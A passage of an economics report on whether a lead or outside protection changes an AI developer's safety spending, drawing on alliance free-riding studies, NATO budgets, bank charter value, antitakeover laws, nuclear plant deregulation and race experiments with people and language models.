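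The comparison does not hold at all for safety spending. An arsenal deters enemies, whereas safety work guards against a developer's own systems, which are no less dangerous when rivals are far behind. A stronger rival makes a state buy more arms, but in most race models it makes a developer less careful. For safety, k in Richardson's equation would therefore be negative, and losing a rival would increase spending. Under Butt's conditions, a new advantage can substitute for other defences only against threats it can deter. A lead over other companies does not deter a developer's own model from causing harm, so it could not substitute for safety work.

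The nearest military equivalent of AI safety is the care a state takes with its own weapons. Tasleem describes how Pakistan's nuclear arsenal limited its options in May 2025, because India could have mistaken any conventional missile Pakistan fired for the start of a nuclear attack. Pakistan had to manage a danger that its own weapons had created. The United States had a similar burden after the Cold War. The part of its defence budget that grew by 28% paid for nuclear warheads and for cleaning up the contaminated sites where it had made them, and the Soviet collapse did not reduce the cost of the cleanup.

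## Statistical studies of states protected by a stronger ally

Britain had both its own nuclear weapons and American protection when it cut its army after 1957, so its case alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed to the cuts. Studies that compare many countries over many years come closer to isolating the effect of a strong ally. They suggest that protected states spend less on their own arms if they trust the protector's promise to defend them. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and it may disappear in the closest alliances or when the danger grows.

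### Why a smaller ally might buy nothing

The standard theory, from Olson and Zeckhauser's *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), treats an alliance's defence as a public good, which means that members benefit even if they do not pay, and that one more member can benefit at little extra cost. If NATO deters an attack, Luxembourg is safer whatever it spends.

Their example has two states, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for arms. Alone, Big would buy 100 units and Little would buy 30. If they formed an alliance and kept buying the same amounts, both would benefit from all 130 units, and the last unit each bought would be worth less to it than it cost. Big would therefore cut back until the total was 100. Little would still have more than three times as much defence as it would have bought alone, so it would have no reason to buy any. In the only equilibrium, Big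 buys 100 units and Little buys none.

The two states also buy fewer units than would be best for them jointly. Suppose a unit costs $1m and, when the alliance has q units, one more is worth $100m/q to Big and $30m/q to Little. These values give the same choices as before. At 100 units, one more is worth $1m to Big and $0.3m to Little, so together they would gain by buying more, up to 130 units. Neither does, because the buyer would pay the full cost and get only part of the benefit.

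Sharing the cost of each unit solves this problem. If Little paid 23% of the price of every unit and Big paid the rest, both would want 130 units. NATO pays for common facilities such as pipelines and supply depots in roughly this way, with each member covering an agreed percentage. Olson and Zeckhauser found that smaller members spent a larger share of their income on these facilities than bigger members did, although the smaller countries that hosted facilities also got some of the money back.

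The theory allows for an exception in times of great danger. Free protection leaves a state with extra money, and a state that feels very insecure may spend all of that extra money on arms. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces were growing.

### The NATO test and its weak points

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964. They ranked the members once by the size of their economies and once by the share of national income they spent on defence. The United States came first on both lists, spending 9.0% of its income on defence, and Luxembourg came last on both, spending 1.7%. The correlation between the rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

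The result depends heavily on the United States. Without it, the correlation is 0.36, which is too low to be statistically significant with 13 countries. The test therefore shows that the protector spent an unusually large share of its income, but provides much less evidence about differences among the countries it protected.

Portugal had the second-smallest economy of the 14 but the second-highest defence share, 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in its colony Angola, which was outside NATO's purpose. Excluding Portugal but keeping the United States raises the correlation to 0.73.

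Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledged that armed forces can also bring benefits that a state does not share with its allies, and later economists built this into their models. The more of these benefits a state's forces bring, the less it saves by having an ally. For example, if Little Atlantis needs 20 units to guard its own coast, it buys 20 even when Big would defend it for free. If those units also strengthen the alliance, Big can cut its own purchases to 80.

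Comparing large and small members in a single year also cannot show what the small ones would have spent without protection. In *Transatlantic security as a political economic challenge*, Kuokstyte distinguishes two meanings of free-riding in NATO: missing an agreed spending target, and cutting spending when other allies increase theirs. Only the second would show that protection changed an ally's behaviour, and researchers need data over time to detect it.

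### Allies whose promises are credible

In *Arms versus Democratic Allies* (2016), the political scientists DiGiuseppe and Poast studied military spending around the world from 1950 to 2001. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether states with allies spend less or more on their own arms. DiGiuseppe and Poast suspected that the answer depends on whether the ally is a democracy, because democracies are less likely to break their alliance agreements. One reason is that a defence pact ratified by a legislature is hard for the next government to undo. Leaders who abandon an ally may also lose votes, but DiGiuseppe and Poast find this explanation weak because voters do not care about every ally.

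The simple averages fit this idea. States without a defence pact spent 3.5% of GDP on their armed forces, those with only democratic allies spent 3.1%, and those with only non-democratic allies spent 9.1%. In the five years after signing a pact with a democracy, 53% of states reduced this share. After a pact with a non-democracy, 35% did, about the same as among states that signed no pact.

DiGiuseppe and Poast then controlled for each state's wealth, political system, wars and rivals' military spending. They found no clear effect when they counted all allies together. When they separated democratic from non-democratic allies, having a democratic ally was associated with about 5% less military spending in the same year. Having a non-democratic ally was associated with about 3% more, but this result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for membership of the Warsaw Pact,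 the Soviet-led alliance.

The effect grows over time because military budgets change slowly. In the main equation, about 90% of any difference in the logarithm of spending carries over to the next year, and the ally then lowers spending again. After 20 years, a state with a democratic ally spends 39% less than one without allies. The equation implies that the gap eventually settles at about 42%. A version that corrects for a possible bias in the carry-over estimate gives a much larger immediate effect, almost 18%, but nearly the same final gap, 44%.

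These figures probably overstate the saving, because they compare states with the same degree of peacetime military coordination. A state without a pact has no such coordination, and in the equation, closer coordination is associated with higher spending. The total difference in spending between a state with a democratic ally and a state without any pact is the effect of having the ally plus the effect of coordination.

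| Most closely coordinated pact | Immediate difference in military spending |
|---|---|
| No peacetime coordination | −2.8% |
| Some coordination, such as regular military contacts or agreed contributions | −0.4% |
| Joint bases or troop placements | +2.1% |

In the first row, the long-run saving is about 25% instead of 42%, and in the other two there is almost none. The closest alliances may form where the threat is greatest, which would raise spending anyway, or they may require more from their members. The results do not show that a state spends less on arms whenever a democracy protects it.

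When DiGiuseppe and Poast added NATO membership to the equation, having a democratic ally still lowered spending by about 5%, but NATO members spent about 7% more than the equation otherwise predicted, which cancelled the saving. Allowing separately for alliances with the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the effect of a democratic ally to about 3%.

DiGiuseppe and Poast also note that researchers found little free-riding in the Warsaw Pact or, before 1979, in the Arab League, although each had one member much stronger than the rest. They attribute this to less reliable promises. The Soviet Union influenced or even controlled its allies' military budgets, which could also explain the Warsaw Pact finding.

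### Threatened states seek allies and also arm

A threatened state has reason both to look for an ally and to buy weapons, which can hide the effect of protection. Suppose that a safe state spends 30, a threatened one would spend 60, and an ally lets a state cut its spending by a third. If all the threatened states have allies and none of the safe ones do, states with allies spend 40 and those without spend 30. A researcher who ignored the threat would wrongly conclude that allies make states spend a third more.

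The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A state may look for a protector because it cannot afford an army or does not want one. DiGiuseppe and Poast found that states with low military spending were more likely to have democratic allies, even after accounting for other differences.

Measuring the threat directly removes part of the problem. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) estimated each country's risk of a deadly military dispute with another state, then examined how military spending varied with that risk in 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. Each additional percentage point of risk was associated with about 3% more spending. If the two studies' estimates are comparable, the 5% saving from a democratic ally is about what a country would save if its risk fell by just under two percentage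 points.

DiGiuseppe and Poast tried to separate cause from effect by estimating three equations together, for military spending, pacts with democracies and pacts with non-democracies. They put the remaining effect of a democratic ally at about 4%, but their reported coefficient implies about 6%. The method is valid only if last year's alliances affect this year's spending solely through this year's alliances. A decades-long threat could violate this condition, because it may have led to the alliance and still be raising spending.

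### Do American allies cut back when America spends more?

Douch and Solomon (2016), in *A dynamic panel analysis using SIPRI’s extended military expenditure data*, tested the second meaning of free-riding directly by examining how the military spending of 11 medium-sized powers, including Canada, Italy and Norway, moved with that of the United States from 1961 to 2014. Four of the 11 (Australia, Finland, Ireland and Sweden) were outside NATO throughout.

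In the long run, higher American spending was associated with lower spending by the others, as free-riding would predict. But the size of this effect varied widely across the five measures of global threat, and it was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two of them. In the short run, the others spent more when the United States did.

The long-run result also changed direction after the Cold War. Before 1991, a 1% increase in American spending was associated with an increase of about 0.24% in the other countries' spending, though the evidence for this was weak. From 1991 it was associated with a 0.3% decrease. One explanation is that all the countries responded to the same Soviet threat during the Cold War, while afterwards the smaller states felt safe enough to rely on the United States. But much of the increase in American spending after 2001 paid for wars in Afghanistan and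 Iraq, and America's allies may have had less reason to increase theirs. Douch and Solomon say these results need more research.

DiGiuseppe and Poast cite other work that finds widespread free-riding in NATO. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, disputes the charge using European spending data for 2022, and notes that slow growth, high debt and rising interest rates gave governments other reasons to spend less. The evidence from NATO is therefore more mixed than the theory suggests.

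### Europe since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 increased the threat to America's European allies. In June 2025, President Trump gave them more reason to doubt American protection when he refused to commit to Article 5, the part of NATO's treaty that obliges members to help one another if attacked. The next day, NATO members agreed on a much higher spending target, according to The Brussels Times' *'Stronger and more lethal'*.

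The Atlantis example shows why threat and doubt matter more together. Suppose Big still has 100 units, but Little counts only half of them because it sees an even chance that Big will keep its promise. Suppose also that a greater threat would raise the defence Little wants from 30 units to 90. The table shows how many units Little buys.

| Defence that Little wants | Big will certainly help | Big has an even chance of helping |
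|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 0 | 0 |
| 90 units | 0 | 40 |

Either change alone would leave Little buying nothing, but together they lead it to buy 40 units. A cautious state would buy more, because counting on half of the ally's army doesn't help if the ally sends no troops.

European states never stopped buying arms, and their spending has risen sharply. NATO's European members and Canada together spent 1.4% of GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, according to NATO (2026), and in 2025 alone they increased spending by nearly 20% after inflation. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, puts their 2026 spending at about $634bn, or 2.53% of GDP. The European Union's 27 countries spent €418bn in 2025 and are expected to spend €454bn in 2026, according to the European Defence Agency's *EU defence spending* (2026).

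The increase was fastest after the doubts grew. Europe and Canada's share of all NATO spending rose by roughly two percentage points a year from 2021 to 2024, from 30.3% to about 36%. It then rose by 4.6 points in 2025, and ICDS expects it to reach 42.7% in 2026. The share also depends on US spending, so it is only a rough measure of allied effort.

Under the 2025 pledge, NATO members are to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5% going to core defence and up to 1.5% to related needs such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. In 2022, seven members met the previous target of 2%, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*. In 2025, 28 did, according to ICDS's revised figures.

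The United States had pressed its allies to spend more, so some of them may be spending more to keep its protection rather than to prepare for losing it. Geography helps to separate these motives from the effect of the threat itself. Every NATO member heard the same doubts and demands, but The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026) shows that the largest increases were in Poland, the Baltic states, Norway and Denmark. In 2026, Poland and the three Baltic states will each spend between 4.7% and 5.3% of GDP on core defence. The only other member above 3.5% is Greece, which has long-standing disputes with Turkey, also a member. Ten members will be only slightly above 2%, and Spain still rejects the 5% target.

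At their summit in Ankara in July 2026, NATO's leaders called their commitment to Article 5 "ironclad". Trump then avoided a direct question about whether the United States would defend its allies, according to ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026). In a reverse form of substitution, the European members and Canada have already filled almost 90% of the gap in air defence that the United States left when it moved its equipment elsewhere.

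### What a developer's protector would have to offer

A government's protection could reduce an AI developer's own spending in the same way only if the developer believed the government's promise. A law or contract that bound the next administration would be more convincing than an official's assurance. But the developer would not have to be certain of help. In the first row of the table, Little Atlantis buys nothing as long as it thinks Big is at least 30% likely to help.

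For the developer to spend less, the government would also have to protect it against the same threat it was spending money to counter. If the government guarded data centres against foreign spies, the developer could spend less on stopping them. It would have no reason to spend less on preventing accidents with its own models, unless the government took over some of that work or, as with insurance, paid for the losses. Compute is more like Portugal's army in Angola, because a developer buys most of it for its own purposes, which government protection does not serve.

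Finally, the protection would have to come regardless of the developer's own effort. In the budget model, a promise of rescue tied to safety spending could raise that spending. Security spending could also rise if the government paid a fixed share of it. But Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large state could credibly threaten to abandon a small ally, because the ally's defeat would strengthen their common enemy. A government would have the same problem with a careless developer if a foreign rival might steal the developer's best model.

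## Statistical studies of firms shielded from rivals or from losses

Economists have studied how companies behave when competition weakens or someone else covers their losses. US banks took fewer risks when they had a profitable market position to lose. US manufacturers became less productive, but no larger, after new laws protected their managers from takeovers. US nuclear plants had, if anything, fewer safety problems after they lost the protection of regulated prices. These results suggest that a lead can make a firm more careful and protection from losses can make it less careful, although the banks and nuclear plants also had regulators that could close them.

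### Banks with a valuable charter

Deposit insurance repays a bank's customers if the bank fails, so they have little reason to check what it does with their money. For decades the US system charged banks a fixed rate whatever risks they took. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this system worked well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s.

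Keeley's explanation was that increased competition had made bank charters less valuable. A charter, a bank's licence to operate, is worth a lot if the bank has few rivals, and a bank that fails loses it. As charters lost value, banks had less to lose by failing, so they made riskier investments and held less capital (the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first).

An invented example shows how insurance and the charter have opposite effects on risk-taking. A bank has $100m in loans, funded by $95m of insured deposits and $5m of its owners' money. Safe loans keep their value. Risky loans end up worth either $112m or $80m, with equal probability, so they lose $4m on average. If they fall to $80m, the bank fails, the insurer pays depositors the missing $15m, and the owners lose their $5m and the charter.

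Let C be the value of the charter in millions of dollars. Safe loans leave the owners with 5 + C. Risky loans leave them with 17 + C half the time and nothing otherwise, or (17 + C)/2 on average. The owners prefer the risky loans if C is below 7. Without insurance, depositors who could see the risk would demand $110m back when the loans did well, to make up for getting only $80m when the loans did badly. The owners would then choose the safe loans whatever the charter was worth.

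In the budget formula, a bank's charter is part of the private stake. Deposit insurance removes another part by paying the depositors, so a valuable charter can offset the effect of a guarantee.

Keeley tested this explanation on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986, using the ratio of market value to book value to measure the worth of a bank's charter. Banks with less valuable charters took more risk. Banks with less capital also paid more interest on large deposits, which insurance did not fully cover. Since all these banks had insured deposits, the comparison tests the effect of the charter much better than the effect of the insurance.

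### Texas thrifts after the property crash

Later researchers did not always find the same pattern. The finance researcher Jie Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, notes that some results depended on the years studied, and that the choices of well-capitalised banks did not fit the theory. A bank's market value is also a flawed measure of its charter's value, because it includes the value of the government's guarantee. In the example, a bank with a worthless charter would have a market value of $100m with safe loans and $103.5m with risky ones, since the insurer would bear most of the losses.

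Jie Gan avoided some of these problems by studying Texas thrifts, which specialise in home loans, during the property crash of the 1980s. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and a new federal law reduced the tax advantages of owning property. By the end of 1987, house prices in Houston were more than 30% below their 1984 level. The crash wiped out the thrifts' current profits for reasons outside their control, so their future business was most of what they still had to lose.

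A thrift in this position has a stronger reason to gamble. If a crash destroyed $5m of the example bank's loans, wiping out the owners' capital, the owners would prefer risky loans whenever the charter was worth less than $12m, rather than $7m as before. This implies that after a crash, thrifts with good prospects will avoid risk and those with poor prospects will take as much as they can.

The Texas thrifts behaved this way. Those with less to lose were more likely to increase their risk, and the link between future prospects and risk became stronger after the crash. Thrifts in more concentrated local markets had more to lose. Concentration depended almost entirely on population density, so careful thrifts had probably not created it by outlasting their rivals.

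### When capital and supervision do the same job

A charter may restrain risk-taking less when other safeguards are strong. *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (Furlong and Kwan, 2005) studied US banks from 1986 to 2003. It found a clear effect in the earlier years and a weaker one later, although charters had become more valuable on average. Furlong and Kwan attribute the change to higher capital and better supervision. If the example bank's owners had put in $15m and its depositors $85m, the bank would never choose the risky loans, even if its charter were worthless.

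A 1991 law also let the insurer charge riskier banks more and required it to step in earlier when a bank's capital ran low. This fits Ehrlich and Becker's point that insurance need not discourage care if the price reflects how much care is taken. But the same law set out when the government could rescue a bank that was too big to fail. According to Furlong and Kwan, this may have increased the hidden subsidy to the largest banks. The ten largest bank holding companies held 35% of the industry's assets in 1992 and 61% in 2004.

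A firm can therefore gain market power and protection together. Having more to lose would make a leading AI developer more cautious, but an unwritten guarantee of this kind would offset some of that caution.

### Managers who no longer fear a takeover

A company's managers may also have less to lose than its owners. One check on managers is the hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires the company against their wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed laws that made such takeovers harder. Unless the board had agreed in advance, a buyer with a large stake had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often needed those sales to finance the takeover.

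Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, used these laws and data on US manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995 to study what managers do when they feel safer. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. They could therefore compare two New York plants in the same local economy, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware, which passed a law in 1988, and the other by a company incorporated in California, which passed no such law.

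| Outcome | Change after a law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | +1.3% |
| White-collar wages | About +4% |
| Yearly chance that the firm closes or sells a plant | Down 2.5 percentage points, from about 9% |
| Yearly chance that a plant is newly built or bought | Down 1.9 percentage points, from about 6.5% |
| Capital spending at existing plants | No clear change |
| Size of the firm | No clear change |
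| Plant's productivity rank within its industry | Down 1.3 percentiles |
| Return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points, from about 21% |

The managers in the study opened and bought fewer plants, and their companies did not grow, although economists often assume that managers without supervision build empires. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager prefers a quiet life. Closing a plant means layoffs and arguments with unions, opening one takes a lot of work, and higher wages help to keep the peace. The one sign of empire-building was that the number of staff in head offices and other support offices rose by about a tenth.

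The rise in production workers' wages is no longer statistically significant if the comparison includes only states that eventually passed a law, and the fall in return on capital almost disappears if large and small plants can follow different trends. The falls in openings, closures and productivity are more robust. None of the main effects appeared in the year before a law, which makes it less likely that states passed the laws in response to changes already under way.

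Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that after antitakeover laws were passed, operating performance fell significantly only in industries with little competition. Wages and overhead costs also rose only in those industries. Strong competition apparently kept managers from relaxing, even when they were safe from takeovers.

A developer with a lead and secure managers would resemble the firms in less competitive industries. It might start fewer ambitious projects and run less efficiently, but the unchanged capital spending gives no reason to expect a large cut in compute. Safety could improve or worsen, because such managers might avoid risky launches or put off difficult safety work.

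### Nuclear plants without regulated prices

Until the late 1990s, US electricity companies were mostly local monopolies whose regulated prices covered their costs. Many states then opened power generation to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent producers or moved them into unregulated subsidiaries. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to increase profits.

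Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared safety at these reactors, before and after the change, with safety at reactors whose prices remained regulated. The table gives estimates from an earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). The last column adjusts for reactors running more of the time under their new owners, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong.

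| Safety measure | Change | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator | −35% | −42% |

These events are rare, so the estimates are uncertain. An average reactor had slightly less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year and one fire every 14 years. None of the changes in the middle column is statistically significant at the 5% level, but increases of more than about 6% in unplanned shutdowns and power changes, or in enforcement actions, are unlikely. For a given level of output, the falls in both measures are statistically significant. Workers' exposure to radiation also appeared to fall, but the estimates are too imprecise to say by how much.

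The new owners could also have hidden problems more often. Hausman chose measures that are hard to manipulate, and found that the regulator penalised these plants less often for withholding information or punishing workers who raised safety concerns. Such penalties were too rare to show whether the new owners hid more problems.

The likely reason for the improvement is that a shutdown cost the new owners more. Hausman cites running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. When a fossil-fuel steam plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs, and it loses all of that when it shuts down. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of replacement power from its customers, which protected it from part of the loss. Ending that protection gave owners a stronger financial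 reason to prevent accidents.

Customers had little influence on this, because electricity is the same whichever plant produces it. An AI leader whose customers have no alternative would likewise have a reason to prevent failures that interrupt its service, because it earns less while the service is down.

### How well do these firms match an AI developer?

The three main studies differ in what they measure and in how well they isolate cause from effect.

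| Study | What changed | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeley | Competition reduced the value of bank charters | Banks with more and less valuable charters | Other differences between banks may explain part of the result |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | Laws made hostile takeovers harder | Plants whose owners were and were not covered by a law | No measure of safety |
| Hausman | Reactors lost regulated prices | Reactors that did and did not change owner | Serious events are rare |

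Bertrand and Mullainathan make the most convincing comparison, but the laws they studied protected managers from shareholders, not companies from rivals or accidents. The banks Keeley studied are the closest match for a developer with a lead, since both have future profits that a disaster would destroy. The nuclear plants are a better guide to a developer with a protector, although they show what happened when protection ended. A developer that gained such protection might become less careful, but not necessarily by as much as the plants became more careful when they lost it.

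A bank can be cautious without losing its charter, but an AI developer can lose its lead by being cautious. In the budget model, quadrupling a developer's private stake raises its safety spending if the price of safety work stays the same. But if each dollar of safety work also costs the developer another $4 in lost ground, safety spending falls slightly, from $7.8bn to $7.4bn. The evidence from banks therefore applies best to a developer whose lead is large enough that safety work does not endanger it.

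The losses in these studies were also limited. A bank can lose no more than its assets, and a government can usually afford to repay the depositors. A nuclear disaster could do far more damage, but federal law caps what the owners must pay. In 2010 each operating company had to carry $375m of insurance, and after an accident the industry would have had to contribute about $112m per reactor, or nearly $12bn in total. The government was responsible for anything above that. Hausman (2014) warns that this cap gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that the study could not directly measure the risk of one.

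The industry pool did give each owner a financial interest in the safety of everyone else's reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators also realised that a disaster at one plant could close every plant, and they set up an organisation to inspect one another's reactors and share good practice. AI developers would have a similar interest in each other's safety if an accident at one could lead a government to restrict them all.

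Regulation is the other important difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, can shut down a plant it considers unsafe, so even a fault that has not yet interrupted production can cost the owner money. Hausman doubts that the result would hold under weaker regulation. If nobody could force an AI developer to withdraw an unsafe model, the developer would have a commercial reason to fix faults that stopped the model from working, but much less reason to fix faults that customers did not notice.

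A firm that expects to lose its future profits anyway has less reason to be careful. Hausman suggests that the owner of a plant close to shutting down for good might skip some repairs, and the Texas thrifts with the poorest prospects were the most likely to gamble. An AI leader might likewise be careful while its lead was secure and take more risks once it expected a rival to overtake it.

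## Experiments: how people and AI agents play when they are ahead

In an experiment modelled on an AI race, players who were ahead took fewer risks in some situations and more in others, but the evidence for both is weak. Experiments on patent races show more clearly that leaders reduce their effort a little, but much less than theory predicts.

### A race between two imaginary companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Players could see each other's past choices and progress.

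The company that was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared it. Players also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points in each round, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

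These rules give a leader a reason to be careful when the cap is high. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90% and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize. It carries a 10% chance of a setback and earns 99 points on average, while choosing Unsafe all nine times earns an average of only 12. A player who is half a step ahead should therefore go back to Safe unless the rival starts to catch up. With a cap of 10%, choosing Unsafe once or nine times earns about 109 points on average, so a leader has little reason to go back to Safe.

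### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the cap was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In a simplified version of the game with four possible strategies, players in equilibrium would choose Unsafe throughout with the 60% cap and Safe throughout with the 90% cap. The budget model also predicts more care when a loss becomes more likely, but these players were no more careful with the higher cap.

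They also expected people's general attitude to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. This choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

The researchers added the group with the 10% cap later. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, so people may respond to risk when the difference in risk is large enough. But 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups, and the difference in how often they chose Unsafe is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

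### How being ahead changed players' choices

After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their fullest analysis relates each choice to both players' previous choices, the player's first choice in the race and the gap between the companies. The table gives the effect of each step of lead. The last column converts that effect into the probability of choosing Unsafe, for a player who would choose it half the time when the race is level.

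| Choices in the previous round | Coefficient for each step of lead | Chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The finding that leaders are more careful comes from the first row. It does not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe, for whom the coefficient is 0.466 higher and becomes positive. The value in the second row is close to zero.

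The paper's title overstates the evidence, since even the result in the first row is fragile. Its p-value is 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. Without the control for the player's first choice, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). A statistical model of the type the researchers had originally planned to use gives −0.286 (p = 0.064). When they estimated a single effect of position for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this was not significant either.

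The rules of the game also make the effect of being ahead hard to measure. Both companies start level, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, and a one-step lead takes two more Unsafe choices. The leaders are therefore mostly people who take more risks anyway, which could hide a real tendency to take fewer risks once ahead. Controlling for the first choice probably removes only part of this bias.

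The rival's last choice predicted a player's next choice much better than the lead did. A player who had chosen Safe and would otherwise pick Unsafe half the time picked it about 65% of the time if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This result was statistically significant in all the main versions of the analysis, but it does not prove that the rival's choice caused the player's. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader facing a moderate hazard slows down only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up.

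### AI agents in the same race

AI agents might advise a developer on such decisions, or make some of them. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same two-player game. They also repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost identical coefficients, which confirms the original calculation but adds no new evidence about people.

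To find out what each model responded to, Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's next choice from five facts: the model's last choice, its rival's last choice, the gap, the risk cap and the round. They then measured how much the predictions relied on each fact. The table's last column gives the share for the gap, which does not show whether a lead made a model more or less careful.

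| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the gap in predicting choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 33% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended more on the gap and much less on the rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe under the lowest cap and almost never did under the highest. Each model played against a copy of itself, and two copies of Opus 5 would usually have stayed level, so its 0% may only mean that it rarely had a lead to respond to.

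Races with three to five players give some idea of the effect's direction, but only for the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for first, and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84% and 87% of the time, a difference too small to mean much. When the instructions described GPT-5-nano's company as run by a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the same bias as in the human data, since an agent that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to become the leader.

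The instructions affected the models' choices far more than their position did. In the five models that Pham and colleagues tested this way, replacing the most cautious description of the executive with the most risk-taking one raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. How an AI agent would use a lead may therefore depend mostly on what its developer tells it to do.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. It never chose Unsafe when the story around the game was about technology, but chose it up to a third of the time in other stories with the same rules. The seven models may have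 understood the game better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but their responses to a lead could still partly reflect mistakes about who was ahead.

### Patent races and head starts

In experiments on patent races, players choose how much to invest, which is closer to a developer's decision about research and compute than to one about safety. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's prediction that a leader invests more than a follower. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. The race also did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened, although the theory predicted that it would.

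In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave some players a head start, which meant that many leads did not depend on the players' own earlier choices. The 94 participants raced in pairs to collect 16 points and win a prize of 20. In each round, a player could invest nothing, spend 0.2 to gain one point, or spend 0.8 to gain two. If both players invested, each got an extra point.

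In theory, a two-point head start saves a lot of money. If both players start from zero, each should invest the maximum for six rounds and they should share the prize, which leaves each with 5.2. If one starts two points ahead, the other should give up at once. The leader can then collect one point a round for 14 rounds, at a total cost of 2.8, and end up with 17.2.

The leaders in the experiment saved much less than this. The next table compares the average number of points players bought per round (the maximum was two) with the theory's prediction for a gap of at least two points.

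| Position at the start of the round | Theory | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Leaders bought only 11% to 12% fewer points than players who were level, rather than 50% fewer. Some leaders were just one point ahead, where the theory allows for more effort. Followers also kept investing when they should have given up, which gave leaders a reason to keep investing too. Players who started ahead still won about 95% of the time.

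In other contests, the stronger side showed little sign of relaxing. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found that people invested as much against a weaker opponent as against an equal one, but less against a stronger one. A head start given to the weaker side is more like the help a protector might offer. In *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024), weaker contestants performed better when they had a head start, and their stronger rivals' performance did not change significantly.

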